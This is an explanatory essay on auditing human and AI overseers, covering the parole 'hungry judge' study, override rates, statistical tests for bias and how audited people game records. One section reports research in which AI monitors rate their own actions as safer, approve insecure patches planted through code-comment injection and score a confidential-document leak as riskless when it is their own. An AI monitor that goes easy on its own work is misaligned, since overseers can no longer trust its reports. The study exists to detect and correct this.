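When an overseer decides the same case differently on different days, the log may hold a clue to why, such as the time of day or the preceding case. An auditor can pick a circumstance that has no bearing on whether a case breaks the rule and check whether decisions change with it. If reviewers uphold more flags in the morning than in the afternoon, and the morning's cases are no worse, the time of day is affecting their decisions.

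### How the test works

Let $F(z)$ be the share of cases that overseers flag when the circumstance takes the value $z$, such as "morning". If the cases are comparable at every value, overseers who ignore the circumstance will flag the same share at each, apart from chance. Testing for a difference between these shares doesn't require ground truth or repeated decisions on the same case.

A difference in rates also gives a minimum for how often the circumstance matters. Suppose software shuffles 2,000 flagged transcripts, and reviewers uphold the flag on 60% of the 1,000 they read in the morning and 50% of the 1,000 they read in the afternoon. The gap is 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 14. So the verdict depends on the time of reading for at least about 10% of transcripts. The real share could be much larger, because any flags that reviewers would uphold only in the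 afternoon offset some of those they would uphold only in the morning.

The hard part is making sure that the circumstance is unrelated to the merits of the case. Time of day would be related to them if spammers mostly worked at night, and so would a case's author if some authors broke the rule more often. A company can rule out such problems by shuffling the queue, or by changing the circumstance while keeping the case the same. An auditor with only past records has to argue that the cases were comparable.

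Testing many circumstances also raises the risk of false alarms. An auditor who tests 20 irrelevant circumstances at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Researchers have tested whether sleepiness, sports results and the weather affect judges. In *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, Chatziathanasiou (2022) warns that some of this research seems aimed at sensational results, and cites legal scholar Holger Spamann's rebuttal of the claim about weather. An auditor can reduce the risk by choosing a few circumstances in advance and confirming any finding on new cases.

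### The parole study

The best-known test of this kind concerns meal breaks. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges on two Israeli parole boards, which handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. Most of the prisoners wanted parole, and the rest wanted a change in the terms of their parole or imprisonment. Each judge sat with a criminologist and a social worker and ruled on 14 to 35 cases a day, spending about six minutes on each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions.

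Judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of each session. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the break. All eight judges were more likely to rule favourably at the start of a session than at the end. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for the severity of the crime, time served, previous imprisonment and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation programme to go to.

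Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges tire as they make decisions and then choose the easier option, which is to refuse and leave things as they are. Favourable rulings did take longer (7.4 minutes on average, against 5.2) and had longer written verdicts (90 words against 47). But the researchers did not measure tiredness directly, and they could not separate the effect of rest from that of food.

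The fall to nearly zero also depends on the few sessions long enough to have very late cases. According to the study's supporting information, the drop is about 45 points rather than 65 if we count only 80% of the cases in each session.

The argument fails if weaker cases tended to come later in a session, but the researchers gave several reasons to believe they did not. Judges chose when to take a break, but they did not know the details of the upcoming cases. The order depended on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived, and the lawyers waited in a room where they could not follow the proceedings. Prisoners in the first three and last three positions had similar records, averaging 1.91 and 1.95 previous imprisonments. None of the 16 board members the researchers surveyed recognised the pattern, and 15 thought the order made no difference.

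### Whether the order was random

Some experts were sceptical from the start. In Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice*, Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judges' decisions, suspected that the judges had arranged the order of their cases without the researchers realising. Jonathan Levav, one of the researchers, replied that the secretary of the proceedings had confirmed the order was arbitrary.

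Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disputed the study in a letter to the journal that had published it. They examined the original data, collected more and interviewed people involved in the hearings. According to Chatziathanasiou's account, they found that boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. These prisoners made up about a third of cases and succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with a lawyer. The critics also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented their strongest cases first.

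Legal representation alone could not produce the whole pattern. Even if every session began with only represented prisoners and ended with only unrepresented ones, the rate would fall from 35% to 15% on those figures, less than a third of the drop in the study. The critics would need other differences between early and late cases, such as the lawyers' choice of order, to explain the rest.

In their reply, Danziger and colleagues denied that the order of cases depended on the prison, but they had data on this for only five of the 50 days. They said too few lawyers had several clients to affect the results. They also added legal representation to their analysis and found that case order and meal breaks still predicted the rulings. Chatziathanasiou objects that they did not say how much smaller the effect became. The objection is fair, because a predictor can remain statistically significant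 even when most of its effect disappears.

### How scheduling can look like fatigue

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that a judge who never tires could produce a similar pattern even if the cases arrived in random order. He simulated 10,000 cases, of which 36% deserved a favourable ruling, as in the real data. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2, with some random variation. The simulated judge always ruled correctly. Each session lasted up to 60 minutes, and if the next case would not fit in the remaining time, the judge postponed it to the start of the next session.

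Near the end of a session, mostly short cases still fit. With five minutes left, the judge could finish 46% of the unfavourable cases but only 12% of the favourable ones. The favourable share among cases that fit is therefore

$$\frac{0.36 \times 0.12}{0.36 \times 0.12 + 0.64 \times 0.46} \approx 13\%$$

The judge's favourable rate falls from 36% to 13%, although the time does not change any prisoner's ruling. The postponed cases are more often favourable, so they raise the rate at the start of the next session. Counting cases by their position in the session makes the decline steeper, because only sessions full of quick refusals reach a twelfth or thirteenth case.

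This explanation requires the judge, or somebody on the staff, to have a rough idea of how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. Danziger and colleagues maintained that judges knew nothing about upcoming cases, so Glöckner also simulated a judge with no foresight. The decline disappeared, but part of it came back when he dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done to avoid very small samples. Long cases are more likely to run past the time limit and end a session, so this step removes favourable rulings more often than unfavourable ones. Together with a slight tendency for similar rulings to follow each other, it produced a drop of about 15 points.

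Glöckner acknowledged that scheduling cannot explain everything. His simulated sessions began with a favourable rate of about 45%, not 65%, and postponed cases probably don't explain the high rate at the start of the day. He estimated that scheduling could explain a drop of 15 to 45 points. But tiredness seems too weak to explain a drop of 65 points. When 23 laboratories tried to reproduce a standard experiment on mental depletion, they found an effect close to zero.

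Chatziathanasiou's conclusion that there is no "hungry judge" effect goes further than the evidence. The critics found other causes that could explain much of the pattern, but did not show that tiredness had no effect. The study is still a poor basis for claims about the size of the effect, or for the common argument that courts should use AI because hungry judges are unreliable. Danziger and colleagues were willing to share the data with Glöckner, but the people who had given them access did not allow it.

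An auditor could easily make the same mistake with a review queue. A reviewer with eight minutes left before lunch may skip a long transcript and open a short one. If long transcripts contain more violations, the share of flags that reviewers uphold will fall before lunch even if their standards don't change. To avoid this, software can randomize the order, and the auditor can group cases by when the queue offered them instead of when reviewers decided them.

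### Decisions that alternate too much

The previous decision should not affect the next one either. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of one result makes the other result more likely next time, even when the results are independent. A reviewer who has just upheld three flags may feel that the next one is probably false. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2016 study by Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue, which found that judges' successive decisions were negatively correlated, meaning that the judges alternated more than they should have if the cases came in random order. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take this as a sign that judges occasionally commit the gambler's fallacy.

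To test whether an overseer's last decision affects the next one, an auditor can compare the overseer's flag rates after a flag and after a pass. If the overseer flags 30% of cases and the cases come in random order, both rates should be about 30%. An overseer who alternates too much might flag 25% of cases after a flag and 32% after a pass. In a log of 1,000 decisions, the margin of error on that 7-point difference would be about 6 points, so the test needs long sequences.

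In real logs, violations often come in runs. One misbehaving account can produce several in a row, and a correct overseer will then flag several cases in a row. This can hide a tendency to alternate between flagging and not flagging. In the parole data, judges who had ruled favourably more often earlier in the day were more likely to do so again. That counts against the idea that they had a daily quota of favourable rulings, but it might mean only that similar cases arrived together.

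Auditors commonly calculate a rate for each short session and then average the rates, which can also create alternation that isn't there. The same thing happens with a fair coin. If you flip it three times, note what share of heads were followed by another head, and repeat this many times, the average of those shares is 42%, not 50%. Pooling all of one overseer's decisions before calculating the rate largely avoids this error.

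AI monitors that read each transcript in a new conversation can't be influenced by their previous decisions. Earlier decisions could influence later ones if a company saved money by giving a monitor 20 transcripts at once. The auditor could then shuffle each batch, run it again and count how many decisions changed.

### What an override rate can mean

An override rate is the share of an AI system's decisions or recommendations that human reviewers reverse. Companies may be tempted to treat a low or falling rate as evidence that the system works well. If a share $e$ of the system's decisions are wrong, and reviewers reverse a share $c$ of the wrong ones and a share $w$ of the right ones, the override rate is

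$$ec + (1-e)w$$

A single number cannot tell us all three quantities. In the table below, reviewers never reverse a correct decision, so $w$ is zero.

| Per 1,000 decisions | Wrong decisions | Share of these that reviewers reverse | Overrides | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 180 | 90% | 162 | 18 |
| This year, if the monitor improved | 20 | 90% | 18 | 2 |
| This year, if the reviewers stopped paying attention | 180 | 10% | 18 | 162 |

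The override rate falls from 16.2% to 1.8% in both versions of this year, but the second leaves 81 times as many errors as the first.

Reviewers may rarely reverse a monitor's decisions because the monitor is accurate or because they check carelessly. An irrelevant circumstance, such as the hour of the shift, can help to tell these explanations apart. If software shuffles the queue and reviewers reverse 6% of decisions in the first hour but only 2% in the last, the monitor's accuracy cannot explain the drop, because shuffling keeps it the same in both hours. A constant rate would not prove that reviewers were careful, since someone who approves everything has a constant reversal rate of zero.

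A high override rate is not evidence of good oversight either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see it. In another study they review, some judges made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it, while others did worse. The less successful judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although such an address was little help in predicting whether the defendant would misbehave.

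### Confirmation bias in people who check AI

Even attentive reviewers may give the AI system too much credit. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well people could check answers from an AI model they knew was usually right.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question, discussed it with an older OpenAI model, and answered again. The model was right on three of each person's four questions. People were right about 55% of the time before the discussion and 71% after it. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the model's answer, so overriding it made them less accurate on average.

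However, they were somewhat critical. The discussion typically multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. The half who also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the discussion did better on the questions that the model got wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

The second experiment gave people more time and better resources. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers stated how confident they were, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and stated their confidence again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final judgment. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

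The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when the answers were wrong. This happened even among participants who received a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims.

That is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out another explanation. Questions that misled GPT-4 may also mislead people who look them up without seeing its answer. A separate group of ten people did the research without any AI and were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else. So there is little sign that seeing GPT-4's answer made people less accurate overall, though ten people are too few to be sure.

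A company could test its own reviewers more directly by choosing at random whether they see the monitor's verdict before or after they record their own. Whether an agent broke a rule does not depend on when the reviewer reads the verdict. If reviewers agree with the monitor 90% of the time when they see its verdict first and 70% when they see it afterwards, the verdict is changing their decisions in at least 20% of cases. Some of this influence may be sensible, because a good monitor's verdict is evidence. To find out how much is harmful, the auditor would have to establish the right answers for some cases.

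### Self-attribution bias in AI monitors

Companies sometimes ask an AI model to check its own work. For example, a coding agent might write a patch (a change to a program) and then decide whether it is ready to use. Who wrote the patch doesn't affect whether it works, so authorship is a good circumstance to test.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, ran this test on ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A language model receives a conversation as a series of turns, some marked as the user's and some as the model's own. The researchers compared ratings of the same action in three formats:

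- In a fresh context, a user presents the action in a new conversation and asks for a rating.
- In the previous-turn format, the action appears as something the model has already done, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it in a single response.

Models often rated an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implied that they had produced it. All the models showed this self-attribution bias, though not in every task. It differs from a preference for one's own style because the action stays the same and only the conversation's format changes.

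The clearest measurement comes from software patches, where tests can establish whether each patch works. The researchers used the AUROC (another name for the AUC) to report how well one monitor's ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. Here, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one.

| Format | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order, per 100 |
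|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 1 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 8 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11 |

The AUROC fell from 0.99 because faulty patches gained more points than working ones, which changed the order of the patches. The company therefore could not fully correct the problem by moving the threshold. If every patch had gained the same number of points, the order and the AUROC would have stayed the same.

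Some of the other effects were larger. In one experiment, the researchers planted code comments telling the model to write something insecure, and kept only the patches in which it did. In one setting, self-attribution made a monitor five times as likely to approve such a patch. In a simulation in which models could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large changes in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

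Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. In a fresh context, ratings for a given model typically changed by no more than half a point out of 10, whatever the prompt said about the author. Letting the model reason more before rating did not consistently help.

The bias was usually much weaker when a model rated another model's work, even if the conversation presented that work as the rater's own. In the patch experiment, the AUROC for other models' patches was 0.99 in both self-attributed formats. A company that tested its monitor on a fixed collection of other models' patches would therefore expect an AUROC of 0.99 but might get 0.89 in practice. Khullar and colleagues caution that their tasks were simple and that they did not study long, multi-turn sessions, so the size of the effect in real work is uncertain.

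### Running the same action in a fresh context

A log that contains only self-reviews would not reveal this bias. Suppose a coding agent reviews 1,000 of its own patches and flags 40. Human reviewers confirm 36 of the 40 flags, or 90%, and nothing in the log looks wrong. An auditor then has the same model review all 1,000 patches again in fresh contexts, with the same instructions.

| | Flagged in a fresh context | Passed in a fresh context |
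|---|---|---|
| Flagged in self-review | 35 | 5 |
| Passed in self-review | 45 | 915 |

The model reached different decisions on 50 patches. Noise alone should produce about 25 changes in each direction. If the patches are independent, the probability that noise would produce a split at least as uneven as 45 to 5 is about four in a billion. This is McNemar's test, which ignores the patches on which both runs agreed because they contain no information about the direction of the change.

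The table doesn't show which decisions were right. The 45 extra flags could be violations that the self-review missed or false alarms from an overly suspicious fresh run. Somebody has to check a sample of them, or run tests if the question is whether code works.

The wording of the fresh prompt might also make the model stricter with everything. To check, the auditor can run both formats on patches that another model wrote. If the fresh context adds just as many flags there, the prompt is the more likely cause. Khullar and colleagues used this comparison to argue that their baseline prompt was not simply harsher, since the gap between the two formats often disappeared for other models' work.

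Replaying a case requires the saved transcript and the original version of the monitor, and it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes in both contexts.

### Replaying cases with people

An auditor can't give a human reviewer a fresh context, as they can an AI overseer, because the reviewer may remember the case. Waiting a few months helps with routine cases but not memorable ones, and the reviewer's standards may change in the meantime. The auditor also can't recreate the circumstances of the first decision, such as the reviewer's tiredness or the pressure of a long queue.

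The usual alternative is to randomly give people different versions of a case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list many experiments in which judges and jurors read invented cases that differed in one detail. These experiments found, for example, that an irrelevant number can move a judge's decision closer to that number. Spamann and the legal scholar Lars Klöhn gave real judges a fictitious case and controlled both the relevant and the irrelevant information about the defendant.

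Changing one detail of a record works well for written material, and much of AI oversight consists of reading. A company could give its reviewers the same transcript, except that half the copies say a person wrote the code and half say an AI system did. Because each reviewer sees only one version, differences between reviewers add noise, and the auditor needs many more decisions than with an AI monitor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference when flag rates are around 50%, the auditor would need about 390 reviews of each version. The result would show the average effect on the group, but not which reviewers the detail had influenced. Reviewers who suspect a test may also read more carefully than usual.

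Some decisions depend on a live encounter that an experiment cannot reproduce. For example, a parole board can't hear the same prisoner again as if for the first time. But it could randomize the order of its cases each morning and take breaks after a fixed number of cases. Then neither when the lawyers arrived nor how long the next case would take could affect which prisoners were heard last before a break.

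## Singling out individual overseers

An experiment with altered transcripts can show that an irrelevant detail influences a group of reviewers on average. The company will then want to know which reviewers it influences, so that it can retrain them or check their work more closely. That is much harder to find out, because the auditor has to repeat the audit for each reviewer, using only that reviewer's decisions instead of pooling everyone's. Arnold and colleagues estimated that most New York bail judges were harsher on Black defendants, but knowing how many judges were harsher doesn't reveal which ones.

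### Many tests and few cases

Suppose a company tests each of 300 reviewers for a difference in how they treat two groups, and none of them is biased. At the usual 5% significance level, about 15 will look biased by chance.

Suppose the company also has 20 reviewers who really are biased. If the test has 80% power, meaning that it detects a real bias 80% of the time, it will pick out 16 of them. The company then has 31 suspects, of whom 15 (48%) are unbiased. If the test has only 20% power, there are 19 suspects, of whom 15 (79%) are unbiased. Statisticians call the expected share of mistakes among the people singled out the false discovery rate.

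The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 300 reviewers, the auditor would single someone out only if an unbiased reviewer had less than a 0.017% chance of a result that extreme. This keeps the chance of wrongly accusing even one person below 5%, but it misses many biased reviewers. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the average share of unbiased reviewers among those singled out. The auditor ranks the reviewers' p-values (the probabilities of results at least as extreme if they were unbiased) from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most 0.05*k*/300, and singles out the first *k* reviewers. If *k* is ten, the cutoff is 0.17%, ten times Bonferroni's. When the tests are independent, the false discovery rate should be no more than 5%.

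Both remedies need strong evidence about each person, which one reviewer's log rarely contains. To distinguish false positive rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with 80% power at the 5% level, the number of innocent cases needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Rates of 1% and 2% require about 2,300 innocent cases per group. A reviewer who reads 40 innocent cases a day, half from each group, would need 115 working days, and somebody would have to confirm that all 4,600 cases were innocent. The Bonferroni cutoff for 300 reviewers raises the requirement to about 6,300 per group.

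Anthropic's human feedback platforms produced roughly 2,700 exchanges per person in a year. Even if every exchange had been a decision on an innocent case, the average rater would have fallen well short of 4,600 such decisions. Common decisions are easier to test, because telling a 30% rate of upheld flags from a 40% rate takes only about 350 cases per group.

A company can run an AI monitor on as many cases as it likes, so the sample size is limited by the number of cases with known answers. Multiple testing is still a problem. An auditor who compares one monitor's error rates between two groups for each combination of 12 languages and 10 topics makes 120 comparisons, and should expect about six false alarms at the 5% significance level.

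### Comparing an overseer with similar colleagues

Reviewers who work different shifts or read different languages receive different cases. If the company didn't assign cases at random, an auditor can try to correct for these differences by internal benchmarking, which compares each reviewer with colleagues who handled similar cases.

Suppose 80% of one reviewer's cases arrive at night, compared with 20% of the colleagues' cases. The colleagues flag 6% of night cases and 2% of day cases, or 2.8% overall, while the reviewer flags 5.5% overall. To match the reviewer's mix of cases, the auditor gives each of the colleagues' night cases a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and each day case a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The colleagues' weighted flag rate is 5.2%, so the reviewer is hardly unusual. To look for bias rather than strictness, the auditor would compare the reviewer's gap in flag rates between groups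 with the colleagues' weighted gap.

*Doubly Robust Internal Benchmarking and False Discovery Rates for Detecting Racial Bias* (Ridgeway and MacDonald, 2009) did this for nearly 3,000 New York police officers and 500,000 pedestrian stops from 2006. When many details are recorded, the weights come from a model that estimates the probability *p* that this officer made a given stop. The stop's weight is proportional to *p*/(1 − *p*).

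The slides for Ridgeway (2021), *Modern Benchmarking and the Search for Unusual Hospitals, Communities, and Cops*, show how one officer's 392 stops were matched with colleagues' stops. All of the officer's stops were in northern Brooklyn, and 40% took place between 8 p.m. and midnight. After weighting, the colleagues' stops were in similar places, and 40% were also in those hours. The method then fits a regression to the weighted stops to adjust for any remaining differences. Statisticians call this "doubly robust" because the comparison is sound if either the weights or the regression is right.

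Dividing each officer's difference from the benchmark by its standard error gives a z-score. In theory, the z-scores of officers who do nothing unusual have a standard deviation of 1, and about 2% of those scores exceed 2. In New York the standard deviation was about 1.4, perhaps because the records omitted some differences between officers' assignments. With that standard deviation, about 9% of officers would exceed 2 without doing anything unusual. A cutoff of 2 flagged 242 officers, and for 90% of them the estimated probability of a false discovery was above 99.9%.

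Ridgeway and MacDonald therefore estimated the ordinary spread from the officers themselves. If $f(z)$ describes how common each score is and $f_0(z)$ how common it would be through ordinary variation alone, then

$$\Pr(\text{unusual officer} \mid z) \ge 1 - \frac{f_0(z)}{f(z)}$$

If ordinary variation alone would give two officers scores near 5, but eight officers have such scores, at least 75% of those eight are unusual. Five officers each had a more than 50% probability of having stopped an unusually high share of Black pedestrians. The published analysis, which also covered Hispanic pedestrians, singled out 15 officers.

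The main objection is that comparing officers with a benchmark of their colleagues cannot reveal a bias they all share. If every officer in a precinct stops Black pedestrians on weaker evidence, each of them matches the benchmark. The federal court's later ruling against the department's stop-and-frisk practices is therefore compatible with only 15 officers standing out. Estimating the ordinary spread from the same officers makes the problem worse. If many officers are biased to different degrees, their bias widens the spread and makes each of them look more normal.

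### Shrinking noisy estimates

The reviewers with the most extreme records are often those with the fewest cases, because small samples vary more. Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each person's estimate towards the group average, and it moves the noisiest estimates furthest. If $x$ is the gap observed for one reviewer, $s$ its standard error, $m$ the average gap among all reviewers and $\tau$ the standard deviation of their true gaps, the new estimate is

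$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(x - m)$$

Statisticians call this an empirical Bayes estimate because the auditor estimates $m$ and $\tau$ from everyone's records instead of assuming them. Suppose the true gaps between two groups' false positive rates have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

| | Reviewer X | Reviewer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent cases per group | 250 | 2,500 |
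| Wrongly flagged in group A | 2 (0.8%) | 25 (1.0%) |
| Wrongly flagged in group B | 7 (2.8%) | 50 (2.0%) |
| Observed gap | 2.0 points | 1.0 point |
| Standard error | 1.2 points | 0.34 points |
| Weight on the reviewer's own record | 15% | 68% |
| Estimate after shrinkage | 0.3 points | 0.7 points |

Reviewer Y is probably more biased than reviewer X, even though X looks twice as biased in the raw figures. Shrinkage reduces the average error over all reviewers, but it can be wrong about any one of them. Reviewer X may be the most biased reviewer on the staff and have too few cases to show it. And if the average reviewer is biased, shrinkage pulls an unbiased reviewer's estimate towards that bias.

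### How many employers an auditor can correctly accuse

In *Audits as Evidence*, Kline and Walters (2019) worked out how reliably an auditor could accuse individual employers of racial discrimination. They used data from correspondence experiments, in which researchers send employers fictitious job applications with randomly assigned names, some distinctively white and some distinctively Black. Many of these experiments send only four applications to each job.

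Suppose an employer calls back both white applicants and neither Black applicant. If race made no difference, two callbacks would both go to the white applicants one time in six, so this result is weak evidence of discrimination by itself. Much of the evidence against the employer comes from the records of other employers. In one well-known experiment, among employers who made two callbacks, at most 56% were not discriminating, and 34% called back only the two white applicants. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an employer in this second group was not discriminating is at most (1/6) × 0.56/0.34, or 27%.

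That makes the accusation sensitive to assumptions about the other employers. Using data from a later experiment, Kline and Walters calculated that at least 85% of employers with this pattern discriminated against Black applicants. Under a more specific model of the same data, the figure was 62%.

One model estimated that 17% of employers discriminated. Kline and Walters used it to predict how well an auditor would do by sending ten applications to each job and accusing only employers with at least an 80% probability of discriminating. The auditor would catch about 7.5% of the discriminators and accuse fewer than 0.2% of the other employers. Among 1,000 employers, the auditor would accuse about 13 correctly and fewer than two falsely, and would miss 157 discriminators. Choosing the applications' quality as well as the names would raise the share caught to about 10%. With four applications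 per job, accusing every employer with a p-value below 0.01 would produce more accusations, but most would be wrong.

Individual discriminators are much easier to identify with more data. Kline, Rose and Walters (2021), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent up to 1,000 applications to each of 108 companies. They identified 23 as discriminating against Black applicants, at a false discovery rate of 5%, so roughly one of the 23 may be a mistake.

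Even with that much data, a full ranking would be misleading. Kline, Rose and Walters (2023), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, sorted 97 of the companies into four grades. Their method penalizes a wrong ordering of two companies four times as much as it rewards a right one, so for a single pair it declares a tie unless one company is at least 80% likely to be the more biased. They expected the grades to put about 5% of pairs in the wrong order and to explain nearly half of the variation in discrimination. Much of that explanatory power came from knowing each company's industry. A company auditing its reviewers could similarly use each reviewer's team to improve the estimates, but it would then be judging people partly by their teammates.

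An auditor could send reviewers matched pairs of transcripts, just as researchers send matched pairs of applications to employers. The auditor would learn little about a 1% false positive rate from ten transcripts, since most reviewers would flag none of them. Each borderline transcript, which reviewers flag about half the time, would provide much more information.

### Raters and red-teamers

Auditors who compare raters with their colleagues can penalize legitimate disagreement. In the study by Wang and colleagues, Black raters gave AI-generated images higher harm scores on average than white raters did, so a Black rater would tend to look too harsh when compared with a mostly white group.

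Red-teamers are harder still to compare, because their success rates depend on the difficulty of the target as well as on skill and effort. Hospitals are hard to compare for a similar reason, because some treat sicker patients. Ridgeway compared patients at one American hospital with patients elsewhere who had similar medical records. The hospital's readmission rate was 15.8%, more than twice the 7.1% average for all patients, but the rate for the similar patients was 11.7%. After allowing for the 287 hospitals in the comparison, the remaining difference was not evidence of a problem.

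The same correction can reverse a comparison of red-teamers, as in this invented example.

| Successful attacks | Red-teamer 1 | Red-teamer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Older system | 30 of 60 (50%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Newer, better-defended system | 4 of 40 (10%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| All attempts | 34 of 100 (34%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |

Red-teamer 2 did better on both systems but has the lower overall rate because they spent most of their time on the harder one. If we weight red-teamer 2's results to match red-teamer 1's mix of targets, the rate is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 15%, or 42%, compared with 34% for red-teamer 1. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain that difference.

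When there are many targets, an auditor can fit a Rasch model, which treats the log-odds of success as the red-teamer's skill minus the target's difficulty. In the example, red-teamer 2's odds of success are about one and a half times red-teamer 1's on both systems, so a single difference in skill fits the results. The model works only if red-teamers attack some of the same targets. If each attacked a different target, the auditor couldn't tell whether a high success rate came from a skilled red-teamer or an easy target.

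Differences in effort also complicate the comparison. A red-teamer who spends an hour on each attack and succeeds 25% of the time finds two flaws in an eight-hour day. One who spends five minutes on each and succeeds 5% of the time finds about five, though some may be the same flaw in different words. The first person to attack a new system also has an advantage, because they can find the easy flaws before the developer fixes them.

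The fairest way to compare red-teamers is to give them the same version of a randomly chosen system for the same length of time, and have somebody else confirm and count the distinct flaws they find. This still undervalues a specialist who finds one serious flaw in an area nobody else thought to test.

### What to do about an unusual result

The easiest response is to retest the person on new cases. Of the 15 unbiased reviewers who looked biased by chance, fewer than one should fail a second test at the same 5% level. A biased reviewer would fail both tests 64% of the time if each test has 80% power. Reusing the old cases would not help, because they contain the same chance results.

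How sure the company needs to be depends on what it plans to do. If acting wrongly is *k* times as bad as failing to act, it should act when the probability of bias exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). Kline and Walters's 80% threshold corresponds to a *k* of 4. For dismissal, *k* might be 9 or more, which requires a probability of at least 90%. For reading a sample of someone's decisions, *k* might be 1/4, so a probability of 20% is enough.

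A case in Connecticut shows why an unusual record should lead to an inquiry before an accusation. Auditors there compared over 800,000 traffic infractions with court records and could not corroborate 25,966 stops that state police had reported to a racial profiling database. They identified 130 troopers with the most significant discrepancies. According to the news site CT Mirror, an outside investigation then found that 74 of the 81 officers still serving were unlikely to have falsified records intentionally. Likely causes of the discrepancies included carelessness, dispatchers' errors and faulty equipment. The investigators relied on the state police's own reconciliation of the records, so their conclusion was not fully independent.

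The police union said the audit had caused "irreparable harm". One of the auditors replied that the audit had never tried to establish intent and that the police would not have improved without it. Both points seem fair. The police had found four troopers falsifying records in 2018 and had failed to respond effectively to signs of a wider problem. Connecticut DESPP (2024), the state's public safety department, later reported investigating 16 officers, far fewer than the audit's 130.

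Overseers may also fight the method once they see the results. Ridgeway describes a scorecard of racial disparities in prison sentences across New York counties. A state commission first discussed it with the counties' names hidden. When the outlier counties became known, their district attorneys opposed the whole approach, and the scorecard failed. A company should settle the test, the threshold and the consequences before anyone knows who will be affected, though even that may not prevent a dispute.

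### How people respond to being audited

People who know how an auditor will judge them can change what they record. Luh (2022), in *Not so black and white*, studied highway searches in Texas from 2010 to 2015, when troopers recorded drivers' race by their own judgment. A trooper can hide bias from the outcome test by recording some failed searches of Hispanic drivers as searches of white drivers. Suppose a trooper searches 100 drivers from each group and finds contraband on 25 Hispanic and 34 white drivers. If the trooper records 20 of the failed Hispanic searches as white, the Hispanic hit rate rises from 25% to 31% and the white hit rate falls from 34% to 28%, which reverses the apparent bias.

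Luh used names and addresses to estimate which drivers were Hispanic. Troopers were about 9% more likely to record these drivers as white when a search failed than when it succeeded. Honest mistakes about a driver's race should not depend on what the search found. After a television station exposed the misrecording in November 2015, the department required troopers to ask drivers their race. Among the troopers Luh rated most biased, the recorded hit rate for Hispanic drivers then fell by 10 percentage points relative to the rate among unbiased colleagues. Luh infers bias from the misrecording, so these results are better evidence of distorted records than of the troopers' motives.

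In an oversight log, software should fill in the group so that reviewers can't alter it. Reviewers could still improve their figures by flagging only obvious cases. Suppose 60 of a reviewer's 100 flags are correct. The reviewer could raise the hit rate from 60% to 90% by dropping the 50 least certain flags, but would miss the 15 violations among them. Rewarding reviewers for the number of flags creates the opposite incentive, to flag too many cases. The four Connecticut troopers invented hundreds of tickets to get better assignments, pay and vehicles.

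Fear of blame can also lead people to do less. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-US Attorney Preet Bharara to Probe Drop in NJ Police Stops* (2024) reports that traffic stops in New Jersey fell by as much as 60% over eight months as police union representatives cautioned officers not to risk their careers. Crashes rose almost immediately, according to The New York Times' *For 8 Months, Traffic Enforcement on New Jersey's Highways Plummeted*, although the timing alone does not prove that the slowdown caused the increase. Similarly, a reviewer who worries about false flags can pass everything, which would eliminate both the oversight and any gap in false positive rates.

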